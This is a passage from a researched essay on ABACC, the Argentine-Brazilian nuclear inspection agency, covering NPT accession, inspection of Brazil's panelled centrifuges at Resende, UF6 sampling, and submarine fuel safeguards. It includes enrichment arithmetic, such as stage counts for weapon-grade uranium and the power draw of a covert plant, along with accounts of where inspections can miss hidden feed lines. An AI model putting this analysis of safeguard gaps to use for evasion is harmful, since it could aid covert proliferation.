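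Both readings are partly right. ABACC was part of a route to IAEA inspection from the start, since the 1990 plan already included such inspection, but it began as an alternative to the NPT, and the two governments changed their minds later. The difference in their timing suggests that ABACC did not cause the change. Argentina and Brazil had the same inspectors and the same agreements, but Argentina joined the NPT less than a year after the Quadripartite Agreement took effect, while Brazil waited more than four years. Menem's alignment with Washington explains the gap better. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and France and China in 1992, without any system of mutual inspection, so the end of the Cold War was leading holdouts to join anyway. ABACC made accession easier, because by then the two countries had to give up almost nothing except their pride to join.

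### What the order gained them

The main advantage of starting with each other was that neither country had to accept limits while its neighbour remained free of them. Each had kept its own options open partly because it worried that the other might explode a nuclear device. Joining the NPT on the same day would have formally bound both countries at once, but it would not have sent Argentine engineers into Brazil's centrifuge halls to judge for themselves.

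The order of these steps also helped at home. The two governments had denounced the NPT for decades, but they could accept nearly all its duties without signing it and truthfully say they had asked for the inspections. The hard argument in Brazil was over the IAEA agreement and Tlatelolco. By 1997 the Arms Control Association saw little domestic opposition to the NPT. The treaty's opponents could no longer warn of foreign inspectors, because inspectors had already been visiting for three years.

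The two countries also got better terms by acting together. ABACC is a full party to the agreement, and under the Protocol the IAEA must treat it no worse than comparable regional systems, such as Euratom in Europe. But the two countries might have obtained the same terms from inside the NPT, which allows members to negotiate safeguards jointly, so the terms owed more to cooperation than to negotiating before they joined.

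Another, more debatable benefit was that the two countries had eighteen months to put their accounts in order between September 1992, when ABACC received the declarations of initial stocks, and the start of the IAEA's comprehensive inspections. A sceptic could say that they could also have used this time to hide material. Each country's inspectors were checking the other's plants, which made hiding material harder, but outsiders could not observe those inspections.

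Joining in this order did not resolve the original grievance. When Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, the treaty still recognised the same five nuclear-weapon states as when Brazil refused it in 1968, and all five still had their arsenals. Argentina received little of the technology it had hoped for, partly because there was little nuclear activity left to supply. By 1995, according to Carasales, both countries' nuclear programmes were stagnating, private companies were reluctant to start anything new, and the Argentine government was breaking up the commission that had built its nuclear industry.

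## Inspecting enrichment plants while protecting their secrets, 1992–2026

By the time Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, both countries had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, but Brazil still did not want inspectors to see its centrifuges. The Bilateral Agreement let each country keep its industrial secrets, and the Quadripartite Agreement required the IAEA to respect them. It is hard to inspect an enrichment plant thoroughly while protecting those secrets.

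Inspectors at an enrichment plant must be able to catch an operator who removes declared uranium, runs undeclared uranium through the machines, or enriches uranium above the declared level, perhaps to weapon grade. The owner wants to hide the machines from a neighbour with its own enrichment programme, and from IAEA staff who may come from countries that sell enriched uranium. Under managed access, inspectors can check compliance without seeing protected designs.

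### What a cascade reveals

A centrifuge has a spinning cylinder, called a rotor, inside a casing. The rotor contains uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas at low pressure or with gentle heating. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Each stage of the cascade sends its enriched gas to the next stage and returns its depleted gas to the previous one. Uranium enters partway along the cascade, with enriched product leaving at one end and depleted uranium at the other.

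The number of stages determines how enriched the product can be. Suppose each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.3. In reactor fuel at 4 per cent enrichment, this ratio is about 5.8 times that of natural uranium. At 90 per cent, it is about 1,260 times. The number of stages needed is therefore:

Reactor fuel: ln 5.8 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 7

Weapon grade: ln 1,260 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 27

An operator with seven-stage cascades could reach weapon grade by joining four of them end to end, or by running the product through the same cascade three more times. Joining cascades changes the pipework, while recycling the product brings uranium of the wrong enrichment to the points where operators attach the cylinders.

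Inspectors learn most from the pipes, the valves and the uranium, while the owner's secrets are mostly in the centrifuges. A centrifuge's output depends on the length and speed of its rotor, and a visitor can estimate the length fairly well from the size of the casing. The bearings let the rotor spin fast without wearing out. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports Brazil's claim that its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of one and that this gave it a commercial advantage. A visitor who counted the centrifuges and knew the plant's total output could also work out how efficient each one was.

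### Checking the uranium without seeing the machines

Under Article 7(c) of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, a country can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive drawings and other design information on the country's own premises or at ABACC. The documents must remain available there for re-examination. Inspectors could notice from the drawings that a cascade was too long for reactor fuel, but they also have to visit the plant to check that it was built as drawn. Because the documents stay behind, specialists in Vienna cannot study them at their desks.

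Article 44 lets a country request a special accounting area around a sensitive step in the process. Inspectors then measure the material entering and leaving the cascade hall, not what happens inside it. On routine visits, Article 74 limits IAEA inspectors to agreed "strategic points" and the plant's records, so the negotiation over those points largely decides what they see. If ABACC concludes that unusual circumstances call for tighter limits, the two agencies must find another way for the IAEA to do its job. The IAEA's Director General must report the arrangement to the Board, so other governments would know about it.

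Panels hide the centrifuges from inspectors, who work at the edges of the hall. They weigh the cylinders of uranium going in and out, measure the enrichment, and draw up a balance as they would at a fuel factory. This can reveal that declared uranium is missing. But if an operator brings in undeclared uranium through one hidden pipe and takes it out through another, the declared figures still balance. Inspectors who knew the plant's real capacity might notice that its declared output was suspiciously low, but the panels make that capacity harder to estimate.

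Cameras and seals at the feed and withdrawal points make it hard to attach an unrecorded cylinder there, or open a closed valve, without being noticed. They do not reveal a connection behind a panel. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites of all kinds in the two countries and applied 1,265 seals, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Unannounced inspections work best against temporary changes, because an operator who has joined cascades together would have to restore the pipes before the inspectors got in. Any delay at the gate gives the operator more time to do this, and a surprise visit would still miss a permanent connection hidden behind the panels. ABACC carried out 17 unannounced inspections in 2024, 15 of them in Brazil. Marzo (2025) counted more than 350 since the agency began, most of them made with the IAEA.

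Swipe samples can reveal past activity. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around the plant with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses individual uranium particles that have escaped from the equipment. A particle of 60 per cent enriched uranium would be very hard to explain in a plant that had declared a limit of 5 per cent. However, undeclared uranium enriched to 4 per cent leaves the same particles as declared uranium at that level. Swipes are therefore good at detecting weapon-grade production but can easily miss extra reactor-grade production, and they cannot show how much uranium the plant made.

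ABACC and the IAEA use many of the same instruments, an arrangement they call joint use. *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Peixoto 2010), a presentation on ABACC's work, lists a gamma-ray scanner, a neutron detector and camera systems at Aramar, and another camera system at the commercial enrichment plant. The agencies also share ultrasonic gauges that measure the thickness of a container's wall. The wall absorbs some of the uranium's gamma rays, so inspectors would underestimate the uranium's enrichment if they didn't correct for the thickness.

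Sharing equipment between ABACC and the IAEA saves money and means fewer foreign devices in a sensitive building. But if someone tampers with a shared camera, both agencies may be misled. The IAEA is supposed to reach its own conclusions, so it has to be able to test the shared equipment itself.

### Earlier arrangements at Aramar and Pilcaniyeu

ABACC inspected five enrichment plants in 2024, two in Argentina and three in Brazil. According to its annual report, inspection plans for Pilcaniyeu, two plants at Aramar and the commercial plant at Resende were approved between 1998 and 2007. The IAEA had gained the right in March 1994 to inspect all nuclear material, so settling the details for each plant evidently took years.

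The Brazilian navy had covered its centrifuges at Aramar before the dispute over Resende. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a 2004 article in *Science*, criticises the IAEA for letting the navy shield a group of centrifuges at a pilot plant there for several years while they enriched uranium. Brazil could then argue that inspectors who were satisfied at Aramar without seeing the machines could be satisfied the same way elsewhere.

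The article's answer is that the plants differ greatly in size, and the amount of uranium that inspectors cannot account for grows with the plant. A measurement uncertainty of 0.2 per cent, for example, amounts to 2 kg at a plant that handles 1,000 kg of uranium a year, but 200 kg at one that handles 100,000 kg. This is a good reason not to treat Aramar as a precedent, at least without better measurements or more frequent checks.

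Pilcaniyeu was a simpler case because it used gaseous diffusion. The main secret of a diffusion plant is how to make the porous membranes, which are sealed inside large vessels. A visitor walking through the hall learns little about them, so Argentina had less need for panels. President Sarney's party could tour the plant in 1987 without seeing the membranes.

A diffusion plant is also harder to switch to weapon-grade uranium than a centrifuge plant. In theory, one diffusion stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most about 1.0043. By the same calculation as before, reactor fuel needs more than 400 stages and weapon-grade uranium more than 1,600. An operator would have to add a great deal of equipment or slowly feed the product back through the existing stages. Centrifuge cascades are easier to rearrange, so Brazil's plants were harder to inspect, and they also held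 more secrets to protect.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2000 Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), the state nuclear fuel company, hired the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro, using the navy's centrifuges. The first module was to have four cascades. Before uranium went in, Brazil had to agree with the IAEA on how the agency would inspect the plant.

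IAEA inspectors who visited in early 2004 found walls and coverings around parts of the equipment. Brazil would let them test the uranium entering and leaving and take samples in the surrounding area, but not look at the centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*, Brazil argued that the machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones, that competitors could copy them, and that it did not have to disclose every detail of the process. After the *Washington Post* reported the refusal on 4 April, the science ministry denied that Brazil was hindering inspectors, according to Agência Brasil, but this was true only of their entry to the site.

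The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges, as it did at plants elsewhere. Its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said it needed visual access to be "absolutely sure that no nuclear technology can be diverted". Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil worried it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in. Such a short delay is a compromise, because it should be long enough to cover a bearing but too short to rebuild a cascade. Brazil wanted permanent panels instead.

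By October the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access", according to Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* describes a visit on 19 October at which inspectors could see the pipes and valves while panels hid the other components. This was a substantial concession by Brazil, because inspectors need to see the pipes more than the rotors to find an extra feed line or joined cascades.

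Inspectors returned in mid-November, and on 24 November Brazil announced that the plant had met the conditions for starting work. Fleming said the IAEA was still completing its assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The next day the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed an agreement in principle, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). He was confident it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests.

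In the fullest account of the terms, Squassoni and Fite write that the two sides "apparently" agreed that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first module but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The redesign was presumably meant to make the casings themselves hide the bearings. The plan also called for extra seals and surveillance where uranium entered and left the cascades. Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* records that Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006. INB has since finished the first stage of the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*.

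Critics had objected to the panels before the compromise. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. This weakened Brazil's argument for equal treatment, because Brazil was asking for more privacy than other owners had. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* adds that the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets.

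The article's main technical argument is that a screen could conceal a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil could declare that its machines were less efficient than they really were and stockpile the difference, which would already be more than halfway to weapon grade. The article estimates that the first cascade could do 20,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and that one bomb would take about 3,500:

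20,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 5.7 bombs a year

This is what the machines could produce if Brazil used them only for weapons, which it vigorously denied planning. Weapon-grade production would also leave the kind of particles that swipe samples detect best. Extra reactor-grade uranium is the more serious worry, but Brazil would have needed a secret source of uranium hexafluoride, and at the time it sent its uranium abroad for conversion into that gas. It would probably have needed a hidden conversion plant to use a hidden pipe on a large scale, and inspectors at Resende could not have found that plant even with the panels removed.

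*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* also suggests that Brazil was really hiding the design's origin. In December 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for the European company Urenco. Germany wanted to try Schaab for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the article cites evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. Squassoni and Fite call the stories about a borrowed design persistent rumours. Both the rumours and the commercial argument could be true, because Brazil could have started from someone else's machine, improved it, and wanted to hide both facts.

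Brazilian officials treated the dispute as routine. Sérgio Duarte, by then Brazil's ambassador for disarmament, said that any country with a new plant had to discuss with the IAEA how to inspect it. The foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said Brazil had nothing to hide except its technology. The United States showed unusually little concern. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in October that Brazil had no interest in nuclear weapons and rejected the idea that the arrangement would help Iran or North Korea bargain with the IAEA.

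In February 2004, at about the time the refusals began, President George W. Bush proposed keeping enrichment from countries that did not already have it. A Brazilian diplomat told the *Washington Post* that this was unacceptable to a country so committed to non-proliferation. Squassoni and Fite thought such proposals revived Brazil's old complaint that rich countries use the rules to protect their own advantages, but they saw no reason to doubt Brazil's basic commitment to remaining free of nuclear weapons.

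The critics had a stronger argument about precedent. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that the NPT gives no legal basis for treating Brazil and Iran differently, and Iran was then planning thousands of centrifuges at Natanz. Powell's trust in Brazil did not answer this objection, because inspections are meant to work even where nobody trusts the government. The compromise partly answered it, since a country citing it as a precedent would also have to let inspectors see its pipes and accept extra surveillance.

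### A safer way to sample the gas

Even where panels block their view, inspectors need to know how enriched the uranium in the pipes and cylinders is. They used to take samples of uranium hexafluoride in a steel tube cooled with liquid nitrogen. *UF6 Sampling Method Using Alumina* (Galdoz, Esteban and colleagues, 2008) reports that sampling could take an hour and collect up to 10 grams, although the laboratory needed only a few milligrams. ABACC then had to send the reactive material from Brazil to Argentina for analysis, and the laboratory had to store the remainder.

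ABACC developed a replacement with Osvaldo Cristallini, an Argentine chemist, and named it the ABACC-Cristallini method. Inspectors connect a small plastic tube containing about a gram of alumina pellets, each 3 mm wide. Alumina is a porous aluminium oxide with a little water bound inside it. The gas reacts with this water:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF

The uranium stays in the pores as uranyl fluoride (UO2F2), a solid that is much easier to transport, and the alumina takes up the corrosive hydrogen fluoride (HF). At the laboratory, chemists wash the uranium out with water and dilute acid and measure its isotopes. Four washes recover only about 85 per cent of the uranium, but this does not affect the enrichment measurement, which is a ratio of isotopes.

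Galdoz and colleagues tested how much uranium the pellets would hold. At a pressure of 10 millibars, about a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, the pellets collected 213 mg in 80 minutes, with the gas supply shut off for the last 20. A quarter of that was more than enough for an analysis. In another test, they collected 75 mg from a nearly empty container in 12 minutes. The results suggested that inspectors could sample low-pressure pipes in a cascade in 15 to 30 minutes.

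The team also compared the results with the usual laboratory method on four standard samples. The largest difference was for uranium enriched to about 4.17 per cent, where the new method read 0.008 of a percentage point lower. It also read slightly lower on two of the other three, so it may have had a small bias, but not enough to make weapon-grade uranium look like reactor fuel.

Other laboratories spent years checking the method. *Qualification for Safeguards Purposes of UF6 Sampling Using Alumina* (2017) describes one campaign, in which researchers sampled four certified materials both ways to look for any detectable difference. *Validation of the Cristallini Sampling Method for UF6* (Amaraggi, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2017) reports high-precision tests by scientists from the IAEA and the European Commission. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, certified the method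 in its *Standard Practice for Sampling Gaseous Uranium Hexafluoride using Alumina Pellets* (2019) and issued the current edition in January 2026.

ABACC first used the method in an enrichment plant inspection in 2024, sixteen years after Galdoz and colleagues published their tests. The IAEA was still discussing whether to approve it for routine use. Some delay is understandable when two agencies have to defend the same measurement, but this was a long one for equipment as simple as a plastic tube and some pellets. ABACC lists "less intrusive" among the method's advantages, which is consistent with its shorter sampling time and with not needing liquid nitrogen. A sample still describes only the gas in one pipe at one moment, so inspectors have to choose carefully where and when to take it.

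### What inspectors can learn about a hidden machine

Brazil could hide its centrifuges and still accept meaningful inspection because a plant cannot enrich uranium without feeding it in and taking it out. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and analyse the gas without seeing the rotor. Inspection would be much harder if the evidence of cheating were itself secret, for example if inspectors could detect misuse only by studying the rotor.

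The panels still prevent inspectors from independently estimating the plant's capacity, so inspectors depend more on surprise visits, on a clear view of the pipes, and on finding any undeclared source of uranium elsewhere.

The timing of the Resende dispute helped the IAEA. Brazil had spent years building the plant and wanted to start it, but first needed an inspection plan the IAEA would accept. Brazil showed the pipes only after months of delay. The IAEA would have had less bargaining power if the machines had already been running, because stopping a working plant requires a much more serious accusation than declining to approve a new one.

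In December 2025 ABACC ran a five-day course on Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA. It included speakers from INB and from the technology centre of Brazil's navy, whose machines the inspectors check. The second half took place at Resende. Inspectors who already know the shared instruments and the layout can get more done on a short visit, but they have learned about the plant partly from the people they inspect.

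## The agency's standing and its open disputes, 2010–2026

The five enrichment plants are a small part of ABACC's work. At the end of 2024 the agency listed 75 facilities, 50 in Argentina and 25 in Brazil, and about half of them were laboratories and storage sites.

### The inspection record

ABACC's latest full annual report covers 2024. ABACC carried out 112 inspections that year, including 48 full stocktakes, and made another 61 visits to compare plants with their drawings. Inspectors took 1,581 readings with portable instruments and sent 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 swipe samples for analysis. The 2025 figures on ABACC's website are similar, with 119 inspections and 98 approved inspectors.

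The number of inspections has barely changed in a decade. ABACC carried out 110 in 2015, when it had 102 inspectors on its list. The time inspectors spent is harder to compare because the agency counts it in two ways. For 2024 it reports 543 inspector-days of inspection and about 1,220 days on which inspectors were available, which presumably include travel and preparation. For 2015 it reports 806 inspector-days, which could belong to either count.

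From April to September 2024, the operators of Brazil's Angra 2 power station moved spent fuel into dry storage. ABACC kept inspectors at the plant almost continuously, because spent fuel contains plutonium and is difficult to check once its storage container is closed. The agency's report gives the resulting rise in inspection effort as nearly 40 per cent in one part and 60 per cent in another.

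Automatic equipment did some of the monitoring at Angra 2. The monitoring systems there and at Argentina's three power stations also send headquarters a signal showing whether they are working. If a camera fails unnoticed for a month, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurements and may have to count everything again.

The Secretariat has twelve officers, six from each country, and eleven support staff. In 1994 it had fourteen people in all, and the agency ran on about $2 million a year. The annual report gives no budget, so an outsider can't tell from it whether funding has kept up with the agency's work since then.

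In the foreword to ABACC's report for 2024, Marco Marzo, now the agency's Secretary, writes that both countries complied with all the terms of the Bilateral Agreement. The summary states more cautiously that the Secretariat found no evidence of non-compliance. Inspections can support that statement, but establishing full compliance would require knowing that neither country had undeclared material.

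Other governments generally treat the agency as reliable. The UN General Assembly recognised its contribution to non-proliferation in a 2021 resolution, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, and representatives of 48 governments visited in July 2024, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Rio de Janeiro. A rule that the Group wrote in 2011 is better evidence of ABACC's standing than praise in a UN resolution, because the rule affects what the Group's members may sell.

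### The suppliers' rule of 2011

Until 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked its members only to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. That June, at a meeting in the Netherlands, the members agreed on conditions for such sales. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, and the IAEA Board must not be considering a report that the buyer has breached safeguards. The buyer must also control its own exports and give assurances about peaceful use, security and safety.

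The buyer must also have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol is an optional agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access so they can look for undeclared activity. The IAEA drew up the model text in 1997, after inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

The guidelines allow an alternative "pending" the protocol. A supplier may sell to a country that is carrying out suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the IAEA's Board has approved. The clause does not mention Argentina or Brazil, but the quoted phrase is nearly ABACC's full name. No other regional body needed the exemption, since the members of Euratom, the European system, already had protocols.

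The formal case for accepting ABACC was that both countries had comprehensive safeguards under an agreement the Board had approved, and that two sets of inspectors checked them. Politics probably mattered more. The group makes its rules by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil were members, so an earlier draft that made the protocol a firm condition could have passed only if both had agreed to a rule that excluded them.

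Jonas, Carlson (a former head of Australia's safeguards office) and Goorevich criticised the exemption in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (2012). In a passage that ABACC reproduces on its website, they acknowledged that Argentina and Brazil work under a "strict model of safeguards inspections", but they objected to treating ABACC as a substitute for the protocol.

They were right on the technical question. A second team of inspectors makes the count of declared uranium more reliable, but it does little to help the IAEA find undeclared uranium, which is what the protocol is meant to do. The word "pending" suggests a temporary allowance, but the clause has no deadline.

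Other countries could also set up a regional agency to avoid the protocol. They would need comprehensive safeguards and the Board's approval, and would have to let a neighbour inspect their plants. Most governments would find this more trouble than the protocol, so the risk seems modest.

The exemption benefited Argentina and Brazil more in status than in access to technology. Both could already enrich uranium, and under the same guidelines suppliers should sell enrichment plants on terms that keep the buyer from copying them. The group has revised its guidelines several times since 2011, and the exemption was still in the 2019 edition.

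### Looking for undeclared sites

The exemption is harder to defend because ABACC is poorly equipped to find hidden plants itself. Its accounts start from what each country declares, and with a dozen officers it has few other ways to find grounds for a special inspection.

Centrifuges have made the search harder than it was in the 1980s. When Argentina announced its plant at Pilcaniyeu, a Brazilian diplomat could judge its size from the electricity supply, because gaseous diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50. The critics of the Resende arrangement estimated that one bomb takes 3,500 units. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant that made enough for one bomb a year would draw, on average:

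Diffusion: 3,500 × 2,400 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 960 kilowatts

Centrifuges: 3,500 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 20 kilowatts

A small workshop can use twenty kilowatts, so nobody would find such a plant by studying power lines. Its operators would still need uranium, but the Common System has a gap here too, because it does not cover ore. ABACC's accounts would never have included uranium that disappeared between the mine and the purification plant.

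The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the same weakness. If a country has a protocol in force and a long evaluation turns up nothing suspicious, the IAEA can conclude that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For Argentina and Brazil, it concludes only that the declared material did, even though the two countries have more inspectors than almost any others. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, counted 144 countries with protocols in force out of 191 with safeguards agreements. Argentina and Brazil were not among the 144.

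José Goldemberg, Carlos Feu Alvim and Olga Mafra replied to such criticism in *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018). Goldemberg was Brazil's science minister in 1990, and Alvim had been one of ABACC's first two Secretaries. The three defend a policy of "trust and verify", a small but deliberate change from Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify". In Reagan's version, inspection is a precaution against misplaced trust. In South America, trust came first and made inspection possible, and inspection has since given each country better reasons to trust the other.

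This describes the relationship between the two neighbours well, but it is less useful to a government in Europe or Asia that has no such relationship with either country and wants to know whether there is an undisclosed plant.

Goldemberg, Alvim and Mafra also propose that inspectors take swipe samples at more laboratories, workshops and stores, as they already do at enrichment plants. Swipes are cheap, and the two governments could probably expand their use within the Common System without negotiating a new agreement in Vienna. The method would work best against secret activity at sites that inspectors already visit, because they would not be taking samples around a plant hidden elsewhere.

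### What the Additional Protocol would leave for ABACC

Goldemberg, Alvim and Mafra warn that the Additional Protocol could leave ABACC without a role. The warning has some merit, because the protocol covers many things outside the Common System, such as uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Unless the two governments widened ABACC's mandate, only the IAEA would receive information about them and make the visits the protocol adds.

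ABACC's existing work could shrink too. Once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no undeclared material or plants, it usually inspects the declared plants less often. For example, it can check low-enriched fuel less frequently, because the fuel is of little use for a bomb unless the country has a secret plant to enrich it further. ABACC carries out many of its inspections jointly with the IAEA. If the IAEA came half as often, the two governments might question why they were paying ABACC to do the remaining inspections alone.

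But they could write the protocol to prevent this. Euratom is a party to the protocol for the European Union's members without nuclear weapons, and it still inspects their plants. Argentina and Brazil could ask for similar terms, with ABACC collecting the new declarations and sending inspectors on the new visits. They would have a good claim to these terms because the IAEA has promised to treat ABACC no worse than comparable regional systems.

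The survival of an agency is in any case a poor reason to leave a gap in inspection, especially when one of its former heads is making the argument. A better reason to keep ABACC strong is that it would be a useful reserve if Brazil ever fell out with the IAEA, as Iran has. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Grossi told the Board that by September inspectors had been able to visit only one of Iran's safeguarded facilities since the attacks. In Brazil's case, Argentina would still have its own right to send inspectors, and more than thirty years of records to compare with what they found. That would help only while the two countries were on better terms with each other than with the IAEA.

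Protecting ABACC might not be enough to persuade Brazil to accept the protocol. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy rules out any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers have made progress on disarmament. Brazil's diplomats raised the same objection in 1968, and Brazil now applies it to the protocol. The navy also worries that inspectors with access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts might learn what the panels at Resende are meant to hide.

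### Uranium for a submarine

The fuel for Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine may be inaccessible to inspectors for years, a problem the IAEA had never had to solve.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows a country to use safeguarded material for nuclear propulsion under special procedures. The country must inform the IAEA through ABACC and promise not to use the material in explosives. It then agrees with the IAEA on the procedures, how long they will apply, and what it will report. As under ABACC's own exemption, the material's total quantity and composition stay on record, and the usual procedures return once the propulsion use ends. The arrangement cannot make the activity depend on the IAEA's approval or give the IAEA classified knowledge of it.

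Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members similarly provides for the "non-application of safeguards" to material in military uses that the treaty does not forbid. Article 13 instead uses the term "special procedures", and it names submarines and their prototypes, while paragraph 14 doesn't mention submarines.

Brazil can therefore argue that its fuel remains under safeguards of a different kind, which fits its insistence that propulsion is peaceful. The IAEA could also use the wording to argue that special procedures must include some way of checking the fuel. But neither text specifies what inspectors may do, and both keep classified information from them, so the benefit of Article 13's better wording will depend on what the negotiators can secure.

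A workable arrangement might let inspectors measure the fuel when it leaves the factory, watch the navy load it, and seal the reactor. They could check the seals when the submarine was in port, but could not measure the fuel again until it came out of the reactor. The IAEA normally aims to detect a diversion of low-enriched uranium within about a year, so inspectors would have to rely on the seals for much longer than usual.

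The risk depends heavily on how enriched the fuel is. If a reactor holds 500 kg of uranium enriched to 19 per cent, the fuel contains 95 kg of uranium-235, a little more than the 75 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. At 93 per cent, the same amount of uranium would contain 465 kg of uranium-235, more than 18 times the 25 kg threshold for highly enriched uranium, and it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

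Brazil told the 2026 NPT review conference that its submarine would carry conventional weapons, use low-enriched uranium and pose no proliferation risk. The type of weapons aboard does not affect what happens to the fuel. Using low-enriched uranium does reduce the risk, but only to a limited extent, because Brazil has its own centrifuges and could enrich the fuel further.

Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, is more pessimistic. Australia and South Korea are also seeking nuclear-powered submarines, and Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes that their programmes and Brazil's will exploit "critical weaknesses" in the NPT and its safeguards. Rauf expects the three programmes to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to 93 per cent or more. Enrichment is a greater concern with Australia's submarines, which will arrive with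 weapon-grade fuel already in the reactor. Brazil will make its own fuel, so inspectors will have the added difficulty of following it through Brazilian plants.

Brazil opened the negotiations in a letter of 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023), and has held regular consultations with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022. The Director General reported to the Board again in a 2024 document of the same title. Any arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it or only take note of it.

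Governments disagree about how much say they should have before then. China has pressed for a separate process open to all IAEA members. Australia opposes this. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the Board that parallel processes would expose safeguards to political influence. Australia has an obvious interest, since the procedure for Brazil is likely to apply to it too.

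The talks were still going on in 2026. In a statement on the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, the EU noted that consultations with the countries planning naval reactors had continued. Brazil told the review conference that it was still developing its special procedures with the two agencies. Five years after the letter, neither Brazil nor the IAEA has announced an agreement.

Work on the submarine is continuing without one. In September 2026 the state manufacturer Nuclep finished its share of a trial hull section, which the builders are using to test materials and welding before they start on the real hull, according to Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE PARA A CONSTRUÇÃO DO SUBMARINO*. The pressure will come sooner from the prototype reactor that the navy is building on land at Aramar, which Article 13 also covers, because it needs fuel before the submarine does. As at Resende,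 the IAEA has the most bargaining power before the uranium goes in.

### Two programmes drifting apart

Argentina has the same right to submarine fuel but no submarine that could use it. In 2010 its defence minister, Nilda Garré, talked of building a naval reactor, but Argentina did not build one. Brazil's naval nuclear programme became the country's largest military investment in 2025, according to *Programa nuclear de la Marina pasa a liderar las inversiones militares* (Carmini, 2026).

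Argentina's civil programme has meanwhile lost its main project. In July 2026 the government of Javier Milei, president since December 2023, halted CAREM, a small Argentine-designed power reactor. It was 85 per cent complete and had cost $600 million, according to *Argentina paralisa projeto de reator nuclear* (2026) by Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet. The government announced a private investment of $1.2 billion in a different reactor. This was a sharp change for a country whose engineers had prized self-reliance since the 1950s.

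Sites and inspections have also become unevenly divided between the two countries. In the mid-1990s they had similar numbers of sites. By 2024 Argentina had twice as many sites as Brazil, but ABACC spent 387 of its 543 inspector-days, or 71 per cent, in Brazil. The fuel transfer at Angra 2 accounts for part of Brazil's share. Brazil also has the commercial enrichment plant and received most of the surprise visits.

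Inspectors work only in the other country, and most of the inspecting was in Brazil, so Argentina supplied most of the labour. The 28 Argentine inspectors whom ABACC called up in 2024 spent an average of about 14 days inspecting Brazilian plants, while the 27 Brazilians spent about 6 days in Argentina. ABACC draws its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries, so a long decline in Argentina's industry would eventually leave fewer engineers who could spot something wrong in a Brazilian centrifuge plant. There is no sign of a shortage yet, and ten new Argentine inspectors took ABACC's general course in Buenos Aires in October 2026.

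Milei's government still wants to sell nuclear technology, and it presented an export strategy at the IAEA's General Conference on 14 September 2026. *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna* (Caldero, 2026) describes the strategy as a plan for sales abroad, not for new reactors at home. A nuclear exporter has a strong interest in its reputation with suppliers and customers, which gives Argentina a reason to support ABACC and perhaps a stronger reason to accept the Additional Protocol.

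In Vienna the same week, Brazil's new nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Authority (ANSN), signed cooperation agreements with its counterparts in the United States and Russia, according to Petronotícias' *ANSN ASSINA ACORDOS COM EUA E RÚSSIA PARA AMPLIAR COOPERAÇÃO*. ANSN has taken over supervising nuclear plants from the national nuclear commission, which also ran research centres and promoted nuclear energy. Argentina had separated supervision from those other functions in the 1990s.

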